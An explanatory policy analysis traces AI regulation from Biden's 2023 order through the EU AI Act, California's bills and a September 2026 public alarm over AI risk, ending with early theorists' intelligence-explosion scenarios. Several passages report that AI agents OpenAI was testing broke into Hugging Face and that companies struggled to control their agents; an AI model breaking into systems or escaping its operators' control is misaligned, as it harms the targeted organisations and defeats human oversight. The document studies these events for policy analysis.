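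President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch and two days before the Bletchley summit. The order told federal agencies to write safety standards and address discrimination, privacy and AI's effects on workers. It also required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used.

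Much of the groundwork for Biden's order already existed. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and in January 2023 a federal standards agency issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had requested two years earlier. In April 2023, six months before the order, the Commerce Department asked the public for ideas on holding AI developers accountable, though Carvão and colleagues describe that request as a result of the order. Biden's staff could therefore assemble the order from work in progress, and its main new demand on companies was the reporting duty for the largest models.

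A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, found that 78 percent of Democrats, 65 percent of independents and 64 percent of Republicans supported the order. Critics objected that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to cover software, and that the order would hold back American companies. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

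The order lasted less than 15 months. Republican voters' support didn't protect it, presumably because few of them cared enough about AI for it to affect their vote. Some of the order's ideas reappeared in other proposals. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also in California's law of 2025, a Utah bill of 2026 and the leading bill in the House of Representatives.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. A model with many uses didn't fit this scheme. National governments noticed the problem before the public did, and had begun to discuss general-purpose AI by late 2021. On 6 December 2022 they agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had launched only six days earlier, too recently for the position to be a response to it.

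ChatGPT's fame seems to have made the EU's AI Act stronger and more specific. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for detailed duties on developers of large models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied against strict rules. The two sides reached a compromise in December, and Parliament passed the Act in March 2024.

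Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, providers of models above 10²⁵ operations that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission and take safety measures. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year.

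Since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Enforcement began 44 months after ChatGPT's launch. The law had already set the start date when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't prompt enforcement.

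These powers are hard to use with a small staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

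The Act's older rules on high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for two years. The missing standards gave legislators a practical reason to grant much of what industry wanted.

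The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) dates that ban from 2 December 2026, only four months after the Omnibus took effect. Legislators could act quickly on a present harm when the victims were easy to identify and the rule needed no elaborate standards. The delay to the rules on hiring software, while those for powerful models went ahead, therefore gives only limited support to critics who think that fear of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms.

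### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced the full version, SB 1047, the following February. It would have required developers to test frontier models for safety before release, and let the state's attorney general sue them over harm. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent venture capitalists opposed it, as did some Democratic members of Congress.

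Months of national publicity helped SB 1047 pass California's legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it imposed excessive standards. Other critics feared that it would deter developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended openness about safety and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The main provisions took effect in January 2026.

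SB 53 dropped the mandatory testing and most of the liability that companies had fought, and Anthropic endorsed it. Lobbying therefore had more effect on what California's law required than on whether it passed. The publicity around SB 1047 probably also helped SB 53 become law, because the governor had vetoed the earlier bill and had reason to show that he could accept another safety bill.

HB 286, a similar bill in Utah, failed in 2026. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the senate. Four months later its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting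 senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, so his party's voters didn't punish him for it. The two states differ in many ways, but the White House had much more influence over Utah's Republican leaders than over a Democratic governor.

### Competitiveness, Paris and DeepSeek

In early 2025, governments began to talk less about AI safety and more about winning the AI race. The third summit in the Bletchley series, in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit. Sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against excessive regulation.

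The order of events doesn't support DeepSeek as the explanation for American policy, although many people connected this change with the alarm DeepSeek had caused among investors two weeks before. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the official aim and asked for an action plan within 180 days. Nvidia's shares didn't crash until 27 January. The plan appeared on 23 July, one day after the deadline he had set before the crash.

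Europe's change of priorities had also begun earlier. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the EU's technology rules in a report on its competitiveness. DeepSeek may have encouraged European governments by suggesting that a latecomer could catch up cheaply.

DeepSeek's fame produced some quick, narrow measures. Within about two weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the DeepSeek app and Australia banned it from government devices, both using existing powers.

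Its effect on American export controls is harder to see. Carvão and colleagues point out that the controls may have pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, but that their full effect would take time to appear. A politician could therefore cite DeepSeek as proof either that the controls had failed or that they should be tighter. Biden's government had published a broad new set of controls on 15 January, just before R1 came out. Trump's government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, withdrew Biden's new controls in May, and said in July that it would allow H20 sales. The huge burst of attention led to no consistent policy because officials who agreed on the rival disagreed about how to respond.

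### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she hadn't known about the ban when she voted for the bill. Once the ban became widely known, child safety groups and state officials from both parties campaigned against it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

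In this case, attention stopped a policy, though the ban was less unpopular than the margin of the vote suggests. Republican senators had been negotiating a five-year version until shortly before the vote, and when those talks collapsed, even supporters of the ban voted to remove it.

The technology industry had serious arguments for a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that conflicting state rules are particularly expensive for small companies, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His group also estimates that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One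 AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions.

The idea returned within months. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous". The White House published a proposal for a national standard in March 2026. A House draft that June would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November, one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, had proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

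No federal statute has overridden the states so far, but pressure can still lead states to weaken their laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but no court had ruled yet. The lawsuits weren't the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already delayed the law in 2025 because it was hard to put into practice.

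### Did attention make the difference?

Attention rarely created a policy from nothing in these cases. The Bletchley summit comes closest, and it produced a declaration and some new institutes but no binding rules. More often, attention changed plans that were already under way. It gave the British taskforce a new purpose and strengthened the rules on general-purpose AI in a European law that would probably have passed anyway.

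Few laws are entirely new, however, so finding an earlier draft doesn't show that attention was unimportant. The European case is more convincing than the others because its drafts are dated, so we can compare what governments had agreed by early December 2022 with what they enacted in 2024.

American policy is the best evidence that changes of government mattered more than attention. Congress still heard many witnesses on AI in 2025, and federal agencies issued 58 AI-related regulations that year, almost as many as the 59 in 2024. But the new administration reversed the direction of policy. Attention can help explain why Washington kept producing rules and orders about AI, but the 2024 election explains their content much better.

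Lobbying had mixed results. India announced a plan to require government approval for new AI models, then dropped it less than a month later after entrepreneurs and investors protested. Companies also helped to defeat SB 1047 and delay Europe's duties for high-risk AI systems. But they lost the 2025 Senate vote, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though Schruers's group had asked him to veto it. Industry seems to have had more success asking for a delay or a weaker rule than trying to stop states from legislating on AI at all.

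Witness lists give a rough idea of whose advice Congress sought. Companies supplied 28 percent of witnesses at AI hearings in the Congress before ChatGPT and 27 percent in the one after it, while the share from universities rose from 19 to 25 percent. The first burst of attention therefore didn't give industry a larger voice. In 2025 the companies' share jumped to 37 percent and the universities' fell to 15 percent. This shift came with a new Congress and president, though by then AI companies had also grown much richer and more important to the economy.

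These influences depend partly on attention. Companies lobby harder when publicity makes regulation likely, and the Republican platform might not have mentioned Biden's order if AI had stayed obscure. But attention helped more than one side. It helped safety campaigners at Bletchley and defenders of state laws in the Senate, and it also gave governments that wanted to compete with China a popular reason to invest.

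| Case | What drew attention | What already existed | Time to action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and British institute | ChatGPT, extinction warnings | Taskforce to build British AI | Five months from announcement to summit | Institute continues under a new name |
| Biden's order | ChatGPT | Voluntary standards and principles | 11 months from ChatGPT | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
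| EU general-purpose model rules | ChatGPT | AI Act proposal of 2021 | One year to a deal, 44 months to enforcement | In force, but high-risk duties start later |
| SB 1047 | Warnings about frontier models | Outline bill of 2023 | Seven months to a final decision | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Dispute over SB 1047 | SB 1047 and the experts' report | One year from the veto | In force since January 2026 |
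| American turn to competitiveness | Rivalry with China, later DeepSeek | Republican platform of 2024 | Three days from inauguration | Still federal policy |
| Ban on state AI laws | Clause in a spending bill | Dozens of state laws | Six weeks from House to Senate vote | No federal statute overrides the states |

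## What did the alarm of September 2026 change?

In September 2026, a resignation post by a little-known AI researcher made the danger of AI a national political issue in the United States. Investigations, a voluntary agreement and many bills followed, but by early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the midterms

The alarm had been building since July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The attack also helped cause the resignation of Jacob Coxon, which later drew more attention than the attack itself. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, reportedly because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* describes incidents like the Hugging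 Face attack as a turning point for him. He considered moving to a safety role but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation on X and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In the same thread, quoted at length in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he added that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

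| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay on slowing the pace |
| 14 September | Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president |
| 16 September | The House of Representatives leaves for a seven-week recess |
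| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 12 November | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns for 11 days |
| 3 December | Three bills on chip exports clear their last obstacle before the annual defence bill |

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should control how fast they develop AI so that people could keep overseeing it. It proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers, and international cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

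In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, yet published a plan to keep building. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks a company slowing down alone would only lose its lead. His view was not new. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the Wall Street Journal noted when Coxon resigned that Anthropic's executives had already urged the industry to slow down. Coxon's post gave Amodei a much larger audience and perhaps a reason to publish that week.

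The White House accord of 29 September was a bigger surprise, because Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" two weeks earlier. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang signed it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord left room for later regulation.

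Trump gave up little by signing the accord. He wanted the industry to regulate itself, and the accord let him respond to the alarm without changing that policy. In August, before Coxon resigned, the White House had also told several companies about a voluntary framework for AI security. The alarm therefore can't explain why the government favoured voluntary rules, though it probably explains why six chief executives signed a public document in September.

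### Why did this resignation spread?

Other researchers had quit with similar warnings and received much less attention than Coxon. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions about AGI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks. Coxon's announcement had more than 170 million views. By paddo's count, it had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI. Coxon also appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and the singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram.

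X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and it can count the same person several times, so far fewer than 170 million people read the post. But the comparison with Leike's post, which would have had about six million views, uses the same measure.

Timing is the most plausible explanation. Saunders and Sharma spoke before AI agents had broken into a well-known company, so their listeners had to imagine the danger. Understanding AI notes that by September the news had reported all summer on companies struggling to control their agents, and that many Americans already disliked the data centres. The midterms were also eight weeks away. The blogger Althouse (2026) observed in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* that Democratic politicians and Senator Bernie Sanders helped to spread the post.

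Coxon's message was also easier to repeat. He named two companies and a deadline, and described the outcome in plain words. Sharma wrote about several risks and, according to Reporter.gr, left to pursue poetry. Saunders criticised OpenAI's judgement in careful language at a Senate hearing.

People also had reasons to believe Coxon. He had built the models himself, and *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. This weakened the suspicion, common among critics, that warnings about AI are advertising, though he still held shares in OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment science team, then replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put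 the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Journalists could now report that people inside the industry's most safety-conscious company largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to continue.

These explanations cannot be tested separately, because Coxon's case differed from the earlier ones in all these ways at once. Luck probably mattered too. Early shares on social media lead to more shares, so a small difference in the first hour can become a very large one by the next day.

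The post revealed almost nothing new about AI. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what pressure to race would do later. September 2026 is unusually useful for studying the effect of attention because attention changed overnight while the technology stayed much the same. The two can't be separated perfectly, since OpenAI had begun to release its Astra model five days earlier and had told journalists that it was AGI. However, politicians could have learned about Astra and the summer's attacks without Coxon's post.

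### The dispute over a communications firm

In late September, Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon while his post was spreading. According to Asianet Newsable, the report cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

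Coxon had denied any such help. When the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked on 9 September whether he had worked with third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", he replied, "Not at all." He later told the Washington Post that before posting his announcement he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote it, but he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

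The conservative site RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) disputes these statements. By its account, the email dates from the day after the post. That doesn't contradict what Coxon told the Post, which concerned only the period before the post. It is harder to reconcile with his broader answer to Baier, unless the firm was acting without an agreement with him or began work after the interview. RedState also says that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's. If that is right, someone at the firm knew what was coming, but it doesn't show that Coxon had hired them. The Post wrote that critics had "little evidence" for calling him a plant.

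Even if the firm did help him, it is unlikely to explain most of the post's reach. The post had over 115 million views, about two thirds of its eventual total, by the time Axios published its interview on 9 September. That was less than a day after he wrote the post, and the firm was reportedly still trying to arrange interviews. The group chat could have mattered more, because ten well-connected people can give a post a strong start. Television interviews probably did more to reach people who don't use X.

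AI's defenders used organised promotion as well. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Most didn't disclose this. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and it infers the payments rather than proving them. The campaigns had gone on for more than a year, so the public debate wasn't purely spontaneous before the alarm.

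Who promoted the post affects how legislators should interpret the reaction, because the reaction to a message that professionals helped to spread is weaker evidence of what voters would have worried about anyway. It has little bearing on whether the warning was true, and Asianet Newsable points out that Pirate Wires didn't challenge Coxon's claims about AI.

### What the polls measured

Voters already believed that AI was dangerous before Coxon resigned. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62 percent feared AI could endanger humankind, about the same as in August 2025. The incidents and the alarm evidently hadn't changed many minds, at least on that question.

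Salience changed much faster, as the television experiments of 1982 would lead us to expect. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reported that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week around the height of the alarm as in the previous year. Even then, AI ranked 22nd of the 39 issues he tracks, roughly level with crime.

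Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterms. AI was "very important" to 44 percent, which put it eleventh. The economy came first with 84 percent. AI's exact rank means little, because abortion (46 percent), gun policy (45 percent) and the size of government (43 percent) were close enough that chance could have changed the order.

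In the exit poll mentioned earlier, however, 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites NBC for a figure of more than half and says that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Voters | Whether AI could endanger humankind | 62% feared it could |
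| Shor | Voters | Whether AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% thought it very or somewhat likely |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | The speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |
| Pew | Registered voters | The importance of AI to their vote | 44% said "very important" |
| Exit poll | People who had voted | AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% said crucial or major |

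The last two results conflict less than they seem to. Pew counted only the strongest answer, while the exit poll combined its two strongest. The exit poll also covered only voters, at the end of a campaign in which data centres had been prominent. Most importantly, Pew asked about AI alone, while the exit poll asked about AI together with data centres, which are very unpopular. In a separate Pew question, 61 percent of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8 percent liked such leaders.

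Neither question made people choose between issues. A Pew respondent could call all 16 issues very important, and many must have chosen several, because eight scored above 50 percent. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem would give a much lower figure for AI, since people who answered "the economy" would usually not mention AI as well.

AI probably didn't decide the election, but it may have helped the Democrats in close races. AI was very important to 54 percent of voters who supported Democratic candidates and to 34 percent of those who supported Republicans. That gap doesn't show AI won anyone over, because Democratic voters may have started to care about it when their own politicians did. In the AP-NORC poll, which Boston 25 News reported, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats thought their party would handle it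 better.

The same poll suggests that the alarm hadn't yet made AI a simple partisan dispute. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and majorities of both wanted the government to keep it under human control. Politicians' positions were less clear. The Irish Times describes Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacking the technology industry at the same conference. But Trump's attorney general, Todd Blanche, dismissed the alarm as an attempt to influence the midterms.

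### What happened in Congress

For campaigners, the most immediate change was easier access to politicians. Soares said that he used to struggle to get legislators' attention. Shortly after Coxon's post, about six members came to a meeting he had arranged with one representative in Washington, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. Some legislators had been thinking about the subject for longer, and years of earlier work had made a few of them ready to act. Representative Greg Casar, for example, had already become worried through a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, according to Mowshowitz.

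The most promising reaction came from the Senate. On 10 September, Semafor reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. Its sources said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. As majority leader, Thune could have brought a bill to a vote. The sources thought the bill might appear within a week.

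Five days later, Thune told reporters he would see whether the bill got "any traction". His aides said it built on one he and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Coxon therefore seems to have revived an existing project. The sources also had a reason to emphasise him, because a bill responding to the week's biggest news story sounds more urgent than one left over from the last Congress.

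On 16 September, the Speaker, Mike Johnson, sent the House home for seven weeks. This ruled out an AI law before the midterms, because a bill must pass both houses. But the recess had nothing to do with AI, and Johnson began it only a day earlier than planned. A few more days would hardly have produced a law. Nobody had published the text of the Senate bill, and Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the committee responsible, wasn't part of the talks. Johnson thought that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump could have vetoed whatever passed.

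Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any single senator can stop. The bill would have required companies to have a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system in an emergency. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he chose such a narrow bill because he thought a broader one would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. No broader bill had passed by December, when AP reported that legislators still hadn't agreed on which ideas to include in a law, and kill switches were still only a proposal.

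Hearings and investigations were easier than legislation, because a committee chair can start one without passing a bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that his Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and asked him to answer 16 questions by 1 October. A Senate subcommittee later held a hearing on "rogue AI". An enthusiastic observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought the senators understood the problem surprisingly well. One senator asked whether the government should simply ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors.

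These inquiries could still affect developers. A company that must explain an accident under oath has a reason to prevent the next one, and the answers may give legislators evidence for a later bill. But an investigation of the July attack might have happened without Coxon. Hawley's letter concerned OpenAI's conduct, and its questions arose from the attack two months earlier.

### What was already under way

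Some measures that appeared that week had been in progress for months. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety bills that the legislature had already passed. SB 813 requires a state agency to appoint independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither includes the kill switch requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. At most, the alarm could have affected when he signed the bills and how he presented them.

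OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on the same day. It had probably prepared most of this position already, since large companies rarely settle such questions overnight. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was willing to support international standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI also contacted congressional offices that day, and Coxon had made legislators much more likely to read its emails.

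The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was probably not a response to the alarm, even though the news broke in late September.

Other responses are easier to connect with the publicity. The New York City Council asked Coxon to testify in October while it considered its own AI safety bills. More resignations followed. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. If the publicity led many engineers to do the same, it would slow development without any law, but a handful of departures will make little difference at companies this large.

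### The Nvidia scandal

In November, a scandal unrelated to AI safety seems to have helped one group of bills more than the September alarm helped another. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and was accused of helping to supply restricted ones to China. Jensen Huang admitted an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied its members. In written testimony to Congress, he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy.

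The government tightened chip controls within weeks, through steps that did not need a vote in Congress. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. A week later, it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist.

Three bills also moved forward. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop servicing China's chip-making machines. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the bills had been in progress for months and changed very little after the scandal. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, the last legislator whose approval was needed. Congress has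 passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one.

The scandal mainly weakened Nvidia, the bills' strongest opponent. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill, and they might have done so again. In September, Jordan Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that both companies were lobbying against the AI Overwatch Act, which had been in the bill since July. By December, senators were questioning Huang on national television about chips reaching China, and he was in a poor position to lobby them.

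This fits Kingdon's theory closely. The chip bills had written texts, supporters in both parties and a larger bill they could be attached to, so a burst of attention only had to remove an obstacle. When the September alarm came, the AI safety bills had no agreed text, and the alarm didn't weaken the position of their main opponent, the president. Attention alone plainly doesn't explain the difference, because Coxon's post must have been among the most widely seen messages about AI that year.

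However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to the safety bills. Controls on exports to China were already popular with both parties and put most of the cost on a few chip companies, while a safety law would restrict the whole American AI industry. The election also gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the matter on their own terms before the Democrats took over in January, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

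Unlike a safety law, the bills would slow Chinese AI developers but not American ones, if they work. Huang argues that they could backfire by giving the Chinese chip-maker Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve.

### Plans for 2027

The alarm may affect policy most through the midterms, even though AI was only one issue among many. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they will choose the subjects of hearings and be able to demand documents from AI companies. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review.

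In November, members of both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which soon had more than two dozen members. They intend to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is informal and can't pass bills or compel testimony, but it could shorten the delay between an incident and a proposal, which was one of the problems in September.

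Several proposals are further along than they were then. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has been adding audit and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement to her bill on frontier models. Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all frontier development. The campaign, which costs at least $1 million, is modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons.

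Democrats disagree about who should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some future committee chairs have lobbied against it because they would lose influence. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one.

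The vote counts in Congress are a greater obstacle. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review therefore expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 election unless a major AI incident occurs. It considers measures that already have support in both parties, such as chip export controls and online protections for children, the most likely to pass.

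## How have the scenarios of philosophers and early theorists fared?

Some of the arguments that filled the news in September 2026 are decades old. Between 1965 and 2019, a few mathematicians, philosophers and safety researchers described how AI might overtake people, who would build it, and whether anyone would notice in time. Their predictions of a weak government response have been mostly right so far. Those who expected a secret project to surprise the world have been mostly wrong about that, but their central claim, about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, remains untested.

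### What is a fair test?

A scenario can be proved wrong only if it rules something out. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that superhuman intelligence "may still be a great surprise" when it comes, even after the idea has become commonplace. Because he wrote "may", no outcome could prove this wrong. In the same essay, he made a prediction that could fail, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

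Many scenarios are conditional. For example, ten years of steady progress don't refute the claim that a machine able to redesign itself would improve explosively, unless such a machine existed during those years. But a theorist who redefines the condition whenever a machine seems to meet it should lose credibility.

A correct prediction should count in a writer's favour only if rivals expected something else. All of these writers expected AI to improve, so its improvement does not favour any of them. A warning can also change the outcome. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have strengthened the fear of DeepMind that led Musk and Altman to found a competitor, so the book's warning may be one reason no single project dominates AI.

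In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. He tested their confidence by asking them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80–90 percent on a set of sentence puzzles where AI then scored 50–60 percent. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should find the two-year question easy.

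### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the oldest of these scenarios in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

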